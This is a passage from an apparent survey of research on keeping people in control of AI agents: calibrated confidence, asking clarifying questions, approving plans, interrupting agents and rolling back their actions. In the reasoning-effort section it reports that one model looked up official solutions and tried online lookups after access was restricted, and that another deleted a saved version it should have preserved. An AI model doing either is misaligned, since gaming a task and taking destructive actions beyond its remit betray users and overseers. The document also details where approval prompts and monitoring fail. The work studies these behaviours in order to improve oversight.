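Both versions worked when tested on 100 very hard maths problems. The model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 72% before training and 71% for GPT-5, which is much better at solving the problems. The critic's figure was 88%. Neither version solved fewer problems than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

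The improvement partly carried over to factual questions, where the small model knew only 6% of the answers. Its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56%. But when the software withheld every answer with confidence below 0.5, its choice to give or withhold the answer was right on only 54% of questions. Withheld correct answers can account for at most 6 of the remaining 46 percentage points, so at least 40% of all questions still got a wrong answer. The ranking improved more than the confidence values themselves, which an operator relies on when setting $t$.

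These experiments tested answering questions, not acting. Saying "I don't know" to a maths problem harms nobody, whereas an agent that stops halfway through moving files may leave a mess. The value of $t$ would also have to change with each action's potential loss. The warning may also come too late. When Wu and colleagues tracked the critic's estimate through worked solutions, it stayed level at the step that contained the error and fell only later, when a contradiction surfaced. An agent using that signal might not lose confidence until after it had taken an irreversible step.

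### Training agents to ask

*HiL-Bench* provides the most direct evidence on asking during a task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and inserted three to five gaps into each by removing, blurring or contradicting information. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent can put a question to a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies the missing detail only if the question targets one of the gaps. The main score combines precision $P$, the share of questions that hit a gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps the agent resolves:

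$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that asks fifty questions to resolve four of five gaps scores only 14.5%. The table gives results for the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
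| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The solve rates overstate the problem, because one unresolved gap fails the whole task. If a task has four independent gaps, an agent that resolves each one 61% of the time would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Still, even the best model left nearly two in five gaps unresolved.

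Reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved a 32-billion-parameter model's questions and solve rate, and the gains carried over between databases and programming. Instructions may not be enough to produce these gains. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method gives one reward for the decision to ask and another for how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

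Asking everything before starting is easier on the user, and training can reduce the number of questions needed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that CLARITI, a model trained to ask questions, matched GPT-5's performance on underspecified programming tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. But many gaps aren't visible at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description without access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

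Agents ask more readily when something stops them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested eight models on programming tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent collected enough evidence to show it, but 34.0% of runs carried on until their budget ran out. Adding a tool for escalating the problem cut that share to 6.7%, with no retraining. The agents in *HiL-Bench* also had a tool for asking, but they could usually guess and carry on. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that acting too early on a vague request may be irreversible, yet in its example the agent asks only after a tool call has failed. On the shared drive, every command succeeded, so there was no failure to prompt a question.

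Ask-F1 also has no term for $L$. It gives a question about the bin the same credit as one about a column name, so training on it may teach an agent to notice missing information but not to judge when the stakes justify asking.

### Training agents to look first

Ye and colleagues measured how much agents discover when they explore freely for up to 100 steps in three simulated environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% of the facts on the researchers' list before reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks, and 18.8% afterward. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5%.

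Training alternated between task runs and exploration runs rewarded for discovery, with five task runs for every exploration run. Each update favoured the runs that did better than others from the same starting point. At test time, the agent can start the task directly, or it can explore first, summarise what it found, and do the task with that summary in its prompt. The table shows average success across the three environments.

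| Model and training | Starts directly | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the models that had trained for it. These models also did better than the others when they started the task directly, which suggests that the training also changed how they handled setbacks. In failed runs, the repeated-action rate fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%. Brief exploration could be worse than none, since a separate agent succeeded less often when given notes from ten steps of exploration. The success rates also don't account for the extra steps that exploration takes.

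An agent can still waste steps after it has explored enough. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, distinguish exploration errors from exploitation errors using only the agent's moves. The agent walks around a grid looking for hidden subtasks, some of which it must complete before others. At each step, the state of the map determines which destinations are useful and which type of error a wasted move counts as.

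| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No discovered subtask is ready | Unvisited squares | Exploration error |
| The final goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Other subtasks are ready, nothing is left to visit | Those subtasks | Exploitation error |
| Other subtasks are ready, squares remain unvisited | Both | Both |

A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. An agent pacing between two destinations is always approaching one of them, so the metric also tracks repeated movement since the agent last made progress. It adds up closed loops and any crossings of the same path or visits to the same square after the second, and counts a move as an error if it increases that total.

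Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for about 95% of the variation in success, while the exploitation error rate accounted for less than 1%. This reflects the task's design, since an agent can't complete subtasks it never finds. GPT-4.1 had its lowest exploration error and highest success rate when a sentence added to the prompt encouraged exploration, and its lowest exploitation error when the sentence encouraged exploitation. A harness that kept an explicit record of what the agent had seen raised GPT-4.1's success from 63.0% to 92.6% and cut its exploration error from 0.297 to 0.053. What looks like excessive caution about exploring may therefore be a failure to keep track of what has already been explored.

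The grid uses meaningless symbols, so the results may not predict behaviour on real tasks. When Park and colleagues turned the subtasks into steps of a pasta recipe, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25% and the model made more exploration errors.

A one-sentence instruction also doesn't reliably correct how an agent divides its effort. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave five models a limited number of noisy measurements to spend on finding good candidates. Three of them re-tested known candidates so often that they ran short of new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, and in one setting it based its final choice on a single measurement 78% of the time. Neither different prompts nor more reasoning corrected these mistakes.

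### Reasoning effort

Many providers offer a setting for reasoning effort, usually from low to maximum, which changes how much computation a model uses without changing the model itself. This setting does not necessarily control how cautious the model is. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested the effort setting on eight models and four benchmarks, two of them for agents.

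On a set of software tasks, all eight models verified their work more often at high effort, whether they passed or failed the task. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also found that as effort rises, an agent can spend less of its reasoning on drawing conclusions and more on retrieving, interpreting and verifying information.

An agent can check its own work and still do things the user didn't want. GPT-5.6-sol read the official solution in the project's history on 15.9% of software tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at very high effort. In another task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a saved version it should have preserved, while its lower-effort run passed. The deletion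 is a single case, but the lookups show that a model can try to get around a task more often when it reasons more.

More effort didn't reliably bring more success either. On 89 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved five at very high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Each task ran once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggested that such reversals are about as common as expected by chance. The highest effort clearly cost more than the lowest, up to 42 times as much on tasks that every setting solved.

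Models that chose their own effort level from the task description did not consistently do better than random choice. Starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest after an outside check failed did at least as well as always using the highest, for every model and benchmark. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's success rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and its cost fell by 17.4%. Some of that gain comes from having two attempts. The method needs a reliable check and a first attempt that the user can discard, so it doesn't suit tasks where the first attempt could do something irreversible, such as emptying a bin.

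## Having people approve and edit plans and actions

A harness can have a person decide before the agent acts, instead of relying on the model to judge which actions need checking. This helps because the user often knows things the model can't look up, such as what the task is for, what colleagues expect, and which losses nobody could repair. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. A sensible agent might plan to search Amazon, but the user may know that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger. The request isn't ambiguous, so an agent trained to ask about ambiguous requests would have no reason to ask, and the user could correct the plan only if the agent showed it.

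Agents can work for minutes or hours, so a misunderstanding wastes much less time if it is corrected at the start than at the end. Mozannar and colleagues expect people to remain useful as agents improve, because some ambiguities only appear during the work. But the user may lack information that the agent has, such as the shared drive's quota rule, so a good decision depends on what the agent shows them.

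### Approving single actions

With an approval prompt, the harness holds an action until the user allows or refuses it. Magentic-UI, an open-source interface from Microsoft Research for agents that browse, write code and handle files, decides which actions to hold in two stages. Developers first label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the harness prompts the user, while scrolling never is, so it runs without a prompt. Clicking a button might be, so a language model judges whether that particular click needs approval. Agents do much of their work in a browser by clicking, so this model decides whether many of their actions need approval.

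The agent also has to be able to wait for an answer. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, provides a function called *interrupt*, which saves the agent's state and asks the user a question. The agent resumes when the user answers, even if that is the next day. Developers have to be careful where they put the pause, because when the agent resumes, LangGraph reruns the current stage of the program from its beginning. If that stage sends a payment before the pause, it may send the payment again.

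Some systems treat silence as approval. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that highlights the agent's next action, explains it, and runs it after at most five seconds unless the user objects. The user doesn't have to approve every step, but an action also goes ahead if the user has left the room. The user can also reject an action, do some steps themselves, and then return control to the agent. While the user is in control, the extension records their clicks and typing. A language model rewrites these as actions in the agent's format and adds them to the agent's history, so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

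### Editing the plan

Users can approve many actions at once by approving a plan. Magentic-UI, by Mozannar and colleagues, shows its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which is less flexible than a computer program but easier for users to read. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and nothing in the plan runs until the user accepts it. If the lead agent decides during the task that it needs a new plan, the user has to approve that one too.

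The lead agent can also assign a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA. It is instructed to try the other agents before asking the user for help. Nothing failed on the shared drive, so it would have no reason to ask, and only the approval prompt would alert the user to the bin.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, which displays the plan as a graph. Unlike a list, the graph shows which steps depend on which. Each node is a subtask assigned to one of four agents (code, maths, web search or common sense), and the links show where each result goes. Users can add, delete, merge or split nodes and reassign them to other agents. They can also comment on the whole plan or on selected nodes, and a language model revises whatever they commented on.

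Revising only the selected nodes protects the rest of the plan, but it can produce a worse repair. He et al. tested this without users, on 1,150 plans they had deliberately broken and paired with written corrections. They ran the repaired plans for the maths problems to check whether the final answers were right.

| What the model did with the correction | Correct answers, maths problems |
|---|---|
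| Rewrote the whole plan | 84.0% |
| Rewrote the selected part, with the whole plan in view | 65.7% |
| Wrote a series of edits to the whole plan | 55.3% |
| Rewrote the selected part, seeing only that part | 54.5% |

The gap was especially wide when the correction called for adding a missing step. In those cases, rewriting the whole plan gave the right answer 86.0% of the time, compared with 12.8% when the model saw only the selected part. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the corrections for the whole plan identified nodes by number and those for a selected part did not. Even so, a user who selects only a few nodes to be safe may need to check how they fit with the rest of the plan.

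### Correcting a persistent task definition

A plan sets out how to do a task, and a new plan can leave out something the user said about the goal. Chen, Serapio and colleagues (2026), in *CohortFlow*, keep a separate, structured definition of the task. Their agent finds groups of patients in medical records. If a user asks for patients with type 2 diabetes ($p_1$) or hypertension ($p_2$), then adds that they must be under 40 ($p_3$), the definition changes from $p_1 \lor p_2$ to

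$$(p_1 \lor p_2) \land p_3$$

A language model interprets only the correction, and ordinary software merges it into the definition. The software then decides which earlier results it can keep:

$$\text{reuse}(v) = \text{same}(v) \land \text{available}(v) \land \bigwedge_{p\,\in\,\text{parents}(v)} \text{reuse}(p)$$

It keeps the result of step $v$ if neither that step nor any step it depends on has changed, and all their stored results are still available. Here it would keep the lists of patients with diabetes and hypertension, check ages, and combine the results again. On the shared drive, "keep the renders" could also become a condition, and the agent would still have it after the harness condensed the conversation.

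Chen, Serapio and colleagues tested the method on 126 corrections they had constructed from the entry criteria of clinical trials. No clinicians took part. Updating the existing definition was about as accurate as regenerating it from the full request history, with F1 scores of 77.0% and 76.4%. Updating was also faster. It took an average of 17.1 seconds instead of 48.6 for corrections made after the definition was complete, and 38.8 seconds instead of 69.7 for corrections made while the agent was still working.

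However, eight corrections were deliberately ambiguous, and the agent asked what the user meant in only one, while the version that started again asked in four. Eight cases are too few for a firm comparison, but failing to ask is a serious weakness in a system designed to follow a user's changing intentions. A wrong interpretation would also become part of the definition that later steps rely on.

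### Editing the agent's reasoning

A person can also edit the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. The 2022 paper on ReAct, a method in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions, includes an early example. An agent was failing a simulated household task, and it completed the task after a person edited two of its thoughts. Editing works because the model generates each token from the text so far, and it processes an edited sentence exactly as if it had written it.

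*Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) replaces the live editor with rules that experts write in advance. When a rule detects a problem, the software can replace a passage, go back and choose a different continuation, or insert a required statement. The paper tests this on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with synthetic cases of sudden hearing loss. The model should recommend steroids if the cause is in the inner ear or nerve, but not if something is blocking sound on its way to the inner ear. If the model claims that sound is blocked but a tuning-fork test indicates otherwise, one rule removes the claim.

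In 1,000 cases that called for steroids, the share of answers recommending them rose from 25.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 83.5% with the rules. In another 1,000 cases that did not call for them, the share of correct answers rose from 58.9% to 77.9%. One rule inserts a statement that nerve-related hearing loss needs urgent treatment, but the second increase suggests that the rules didn't simply push the model toward recommending steroids, since that should have made these answers worse.

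The software made an average of 17.1 edits per case in the first group, far more than a person would want to make by hand. The edited reasoning also led to single answers to narrow, templated cases, not actions by an agent. Editing the reasoning can help only while the reasoning still affects the action. In Rahn and colleagues' button game, the reasoning no longer affected the agent's choice by the seventeenth turn.

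### Does collaboration improve results?

Huq and colleagues compared people and agents working separately and together on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses functional copies of websites. Three of the researchers acted as the users.

| Who did the task | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
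| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, a little human help nearly doubled the agent's success rate. People typically stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or made an obvious mistake, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. But a person and the agent together beat a person working alone by only six percentage points, or fewer than two of the 27 tasks. With the weaker Llama model, they did worse than a person alone.

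The users knew the system well, and Huq and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which users tried the modes may have affected the results. The step counts also don't include the time users spent watching the agent. At up to five seconds per suggestion, a person could spend about 32 seconds watching GPT-4o's 6.4 steps. GPT-4o is an old model, and people would probably have less to correct with a stronger agent.

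In a user study by He and colleagues, people didn't answer more questions correctly when they had more tools for editing plans. Thirteen people from one industry research lab each worked on eight questions, starting from plans that could contain errors. For four questions, they could make simple edits to the plan's graph and comment on the whole plan. For the other four, they could also comment on selected nodes, and merge or split nodes with a model's help. They answered 71.2% of the questions correctly (37 of 52) with the basic tools and 63.5% (33 of 52) with the full set.

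That difference is too small to show that the extra tools did harm. Participants found merging and splitting less mentally demanding than editing everything by hand, but they made more edits with the full set of tools, an average of 45 instead of 30. As sessions went on, they became more willing to accept plausible results without checking them. The study had no unedited plans for comparison, so it can't show how much editing helped.

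Recruiting people is slow, so researchers sometimes simulate the user. Mozannar and colleagues did this on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require browsing and reading files. Their tests were partly inspired by Collaborative Gym, a 2024 framework for studying how people and agents work together. The researchers suggest that such tests could help tune how readily an agent asks for help, since there is no reliable data on when it should interrupt. Tests with simulated users can measure how much a useful answer improves the work, but not how interruptions affect a person who is tired or busy with another job.

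Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on standard benchmarks without a user and approved every action automatically. With GPT-4o, it completed 72.2% of the tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. This score doesn't measure the benefit of supervising the agent.

### Clearing the drive with a plan or with approvals

Suppose the user reviews the agent's plans. The agent proposes to list the folders, find a large one that nobody has opened for a year, move it to the bin and check that 200 GB is free. The user accepts. After the move, the agent finds that files in the bin still count against the quota, so it proposes a second plan that empties the bin. The user changes this to "permanently delete only `renders-2023`, after IT confirms that a backup exists". The user has made two decisions, and the files that colleagues had put in the bin are not deleted.

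This works only if the agent treats the unexpected quota rule as a reason to make a new plan. If it counts emptying the bin as part of freeing the space, the user never sees that step.

Now suppose the user approves actions one by one. The harness prompts the user before the agent lists the folders, before it moves the renders and before it empties the bin. The last prompt is certain to appear, but allowing the action destroys the colleagues' files, and refusing it leaves the drive full. To delete only the renders, the user has to refuse and then type a new instruction.

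On a longer job, the number of decisions depends much more on the method. The last column below is for a job in which the agent lists 50 folders, moves ten of them and empties the bin once.

| What needs a decision | Decisions, short job | Decisions, long job |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 3 | 61 |
| Every action that changes something | 2 | 11 |
| Irreversible actions only | 1 | 1 |
| The plan and one revision | 2 | 2 |

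When an agent asks for approval only before irreversible actions, the user has the fewest decisions to make, but makes them without having followed the work. For example, "Empty the recycle bin?" looks routine to a user who doesn't know what colleagues have put there. Reviewing a plan takes longer than answering one prompt, but it lets the user choose an option that the agent didn't suggest.

### The cost of interrupting people

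People delegate work so that they can do something else. Each approval request interrupts them, and the agent may sit idle until they reply. Supporters of approval answer that only consequential steps need a decision, and Mozannar and colleagues designed Magentic-UI to interrupt as little as possible. Anthropic's estimate supports their argument, since it implies that about two actions in a run of 250 actions are irreversible.

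The number of prompts also depends on false alarms. If the harness flags both irreversible actions and 5% of the 248 harmless ones, the user gets about 14 prompts, 12 of them unnecessary. People may then start approving prompts by habit and be less likely to notice the dangerous actions.

Morae, a 2025 agent that operates websites for blind and low-vision users, pauses when the user has a real choice to make, such as between several products at the same price. This protects the user's preferences even when the next step can be undone. Pausing for choices doesn't replace asking about irreversible steps, because an agent that sees only one way to free space on the drive might empty the bin without asking.

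A system can also make it easier for a busy user to tell when the agent needs help. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small window visible while an agent operates a computer in the background. A second model compares screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether the result fits the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. The window turns yellow after more than three errors in a row, then orange, then red after more than eight. At red, the software pauses the agent. When the user returns to the agent's work, Sidekick stops the agent and plays a summary of what it has done.

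Chang and colleagues tested this with 30 people who did arithmetic while an agent copied grades into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent make two mistakes in each column of 16 entries. An average of 1.31 spreadsheet errors remained with Sidekick, compared with 2.51 when participants had only a chat log and 2.32 when they also had a small window of text updates. Participants didn't check on the agent significantly more often with Sidekick, nor did their arithmetic scores differ significantly. Their combined score was 163 points with Sidekick and 148 with the chat log, but the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.079$).

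The text window alone had no clear benefit. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Sidekick could give users the same false reassurance when an agent successfully carries out the wrong action. On the shared drive, each step did what the agent intended, so the window might well have stayed green while the agent emptied the bin.

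## Letting the agent run while the user watches and interrupts

A user can let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving steps in advance. This avoids unnecessary approval prompts. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require a person to approve every action. It advises against rules that would require such approval, because they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

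### What Claude Code users do

The evidence comes mainly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, which it could not do with its customers' tool calls. Claude again classified the data, because privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting it themselves. The researchers divided sessions into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

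By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. In sessions with full auto-approval, it runs every action without asking.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check actions beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting.

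The agent also stops itself. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Users therefore don't have to catch every problem themselves, although Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

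The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Few users will watch a whole turn of that length. Suppose someone glances at the screen every five minutes while the agent clears the shared drive. If the agent empties the bin two seconds after moving the files there, the chance that a glance falls in that gap is 2/300, or about 0.7%.

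### What the interruption rate can show

The interruption rate doesn't show whether users interrupted the right actions, although active monitoring would raise it. Suppose experienced users watch 1,000 turns and interrupt 90 of them, and in 20 of the 1,000 the agent does something that needs stopping. Supervision is working well if the users catch 18 of those 20, but interrupting at random would catch only about two. The interruption rate is 9% either way, and Anthropic has no count of the harmful actions that nobody stopped.

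The published reasons for interrupting don't show how often interruptions prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude judged that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and 14% happened because users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but no published category is specifically about that, and the list covers only common reasons.

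The interruption rate could also rise without anyone watching more closely. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt only in auto-approved sessions, in a quarter of the turns. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, raising the share of auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% raises the interruption rate from 5% to 10%. This is close to what Anthropic found, even though the users in this example have only changed how they make corrections.

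Anthropic offers other explanations too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push new users toward approvals. The sample includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to work this way from the start.

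Two other findings make the rate harder to interpret. Among customers' own agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical on long tasks and that experienced users may bring more of the complex work. But the figures would look the same if people supervised less as the work became harder to follow. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced users as good signs. Both interpretations could be right, but then neither a high rate nor a low one is enough by itself to show that supervision is good.

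### How a message reaches a running agent

An agent can't respond to a message the moment a user types it, because the model works only from the prompt the harness has already sent. The harness can handle the message in several ways.

| Method | When it takes effect | What happens to finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | After the current step | It stays as it is |
| Hard stop | At once, if the harness can cancel the step | It stays, perhaps with one step half done |
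| Return to a checkpoint | After the harness restores a saved state | The harness discards work done since the checkpoint |
| Update merged into the task | When the agent next plans | It stays unless a check finds a conflict |

A queued message waits until the current step ends, and the harness then adds it to the next prompt. The agent loses no work, but the message can't stop a step that is already running. Zhai and colleagues reduce the delay by checking for messages after every event in the run, including each piece of reasoning. A message sent while the model is reasoning can then reach it before its next action.

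A hard stop cancels the model's response or kills the command the model started. This is faster, but a command that dies halfway may have deleted some files and left others, so the agent needs to inspect the drive before it continues. The harness also can't recall an email that has been sent or stop a job that another company's server has accepted.

A checkpoint can save the conversation, the files or both. Restoring only the conversation leaves the agent with a history that no longer matches the files. Restoring the files can erase work other people have done since the checkpoint, as Waghmare and Sufi's tests with saved copies showed.

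Merging an update changes the agent's record of the task without restarting the agent. CohortFlow does this when it adds an age limit to a search for patients. The agent then continues under the new condition, but the update doesn't fix earlier actions that violated that condition. All of these methods still depend on the agent following the new instruction, and researchers have tested separately whether agents do.

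Zhai and colleagues claim that users of current agents must either wait for a result that may be wrong or interrupt and lose all progress. The Claude Code figures suggest that interrupting doesn't always lose all progress. Nearly a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections, which people would have less reason to do if the agent then discarded its work. Deciding automatically which finished steps to keep is harder, and Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for it.

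### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

The rule depends on how far the agent can undo each action. Zhai and colleagues use four classes, which roughly match those of Waghmare and Sufi. Idempotent (I) actions change nothing, reversible (R) actions have an exact inverse, compensable (K) actions need a further action to make the result acceptable, and irreversible (X) actions have no practical remedy.

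Suppose a revision arrives after $n$ steps, and the agent keeps the first $k$ of them. The cost of adapting is

$$\text{cost}(k) = C_{\text{comp}}(k) + C_{\text{waste}}(k)$$

where $C_{\text{comp}}$ is the cost of undoing or compensating for the later steps and $C_{\text{waste}}$ is the work lost by discarding them. Both costs grow as the agent goes further back, so it should keep as many steps as it can. The rule counts a set of early steps as safe to keep if all its K and X actions fit the revised task. If the earliest one that doesn't fit is step $i$, the best choice is $k^*=i-1$.

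The algorithm, called the Revision Absorber, works as follows:

1. A language model checks each K or X action in order against the revised task and stops at the first conflict.
2. The software goes through every step from there on. It reverses R actions, compensates for K actions and runs a fallback for X actions.
3. It cuts the agent's history back to step $k^*$.
4. The agent makes a new plan from the current state of the world.

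Zhai and colleagues prove that this rule has the lowest cost, but only among methods that keep every step up to some point and undo the rest. A method that could undo step 5 and keep steps 6 to 10 might cost less.

### A revision after three steps

Suppose the user wants 300 GB of free space this time, and the agent permanently deletes the renders instead of moving them to the bin. After the third step in the table, the user writes: "Keep the renders. The client wants them."

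| Step | Class | Does it conflict? | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List folders by size | I | No check needed | Keeps it |
| 2. Delete `renders-2023`, the only copy (240 GB) | X | Yes | Runs the fallback, but can't restore the folder |
| 3. Move 90 GB of old scans to an archive disk | R | No check made | Moves the scans back |

The earliest conflict is step 2, so $k^*=1$. The agent returns to the point just after it listed the folders, but the renders are still gone. It has also moved the scans back, although the user never objected to moving them, and it will probably have to move them again to free enough space.

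If we count each discarded step and each undo as one unit and ignore the fallback, the rollback totals 3 units, and starting again from the beginning would total 4. Keeping all three steps and telling the user about the loss would total 0, with the same outcome for the renders. The rule doesn't allow this option, because step 2 conflicts with the revision. But when the conflicting action is irreversible, removing steps from the history doesn't remove the conflict.

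The rule makes more sense if the IT department has a backup. Step 2 is then compensable, so the agent can ask IT for the folder and look for another way to free space. Even then, the algorithm moves the scans back first.

If step 2 had only moved the renders to the bin, it would be an R action, which the algorithm doesn't check for conflicts. With no K or X action in the history, the algorithm would undo nothing. The renders would stay in the bin unless the agent's new plan included moving them back.

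### How well the rule worked

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. In each run, the revision arrived just after the first K or X action and contradicted it. One revision changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for the dinner. The main agent used DeepSeek-V3, and a separate instance of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table also includes a smaller test on Claude Haiku 4.5.

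| Response to the revision | Quality, DeepSeek-V3 | Steps discarded, DeepSeek-V3 | Quality, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 3.74 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 2.48 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 2.07 |
| Return to a checkpoint | 2.96 | 3.35 | Not tested |
| Roll back to the first K action | 2.90 | 0.74 | Not tested |
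| Add the message and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 1.88 |
| Ignore the message | 1.99 | 0 | 2.08 |

With DeepSeek-V3, the algorithm scored about as well as restarting and discarded far fewer steps, partly because of the test's design. Eight harmless or reversible steps came before the first conflict, and the revision arrived immediately after it, so the algorithm had only one step to discard. The saving in total steps, including the new work, was much smaller. Runs averaged 27.6 steps with the algorithm and 30.2 with restarting, and the algorithm used 17% more tokens.

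On Claude Haiku 4.5, the algorithm scored no better than ignoring the user. Restarting scored 0.41 points higher than the algorithm, a little over two standard errors with 60 runs each. Zhai and colleagues say the algorithm needs an agent that can make a coherent new plan after a rollback. This is a serious limitation because a user can't easily know beforehand whether the agent can do this.

The benefit also depended on the kind of revision. With DeepSeek-V3, when the user narrowed the task, for example by adding a budget limit, the algorithm scored 2.72 and simply adding the message scored 1.92. When the user only asked for something extra, the algorithm scored 3.60 and adding the message scored 3.63. A harness could reasonably queue additions, such as a request to invite another team, and roll back only for new limits, such as "spend no more than 5,000".

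One of the paper's breakdowns, which compares tasks with four different shares of harmless or reversible tools, raises doubts about the average benefit. Adding the message and carrying on scored between 2.78 and 3.70 across the four levels, so its overall average can't be 2.78, as reported, if both tables cover the same runs evenly. The algorithm beat this approach at only one of the four levels.

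The timing of a revision also mattered in simulations that used scripted responses instead of a real model. A revision that arrived before any K or X action caused no wasted work. Once all those actions had gone through, every method ended up with similar quality, from 2.89 to 3.11, so good rollback does not make up for stepping in late.

### Time spent waiting for people

Supporters of interruption also argue that frequent approvals leave agents idle. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the study's finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

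Agents spent some of that time waiting for instructions, decisions and feedback rather than approvals, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes of a 100-minute session and waits for the other 80, including 20 minutes for approvals. Removing every approval would shorten the session to 80 minutes, but the agent would still spend 75% of it waiting.

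An idle agent may not be a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. He also notes that agents don't indicate how urgent their requests are. One engineer in the study compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. If agents ranked their requests, people could answer the important ones first without giving up approvals.

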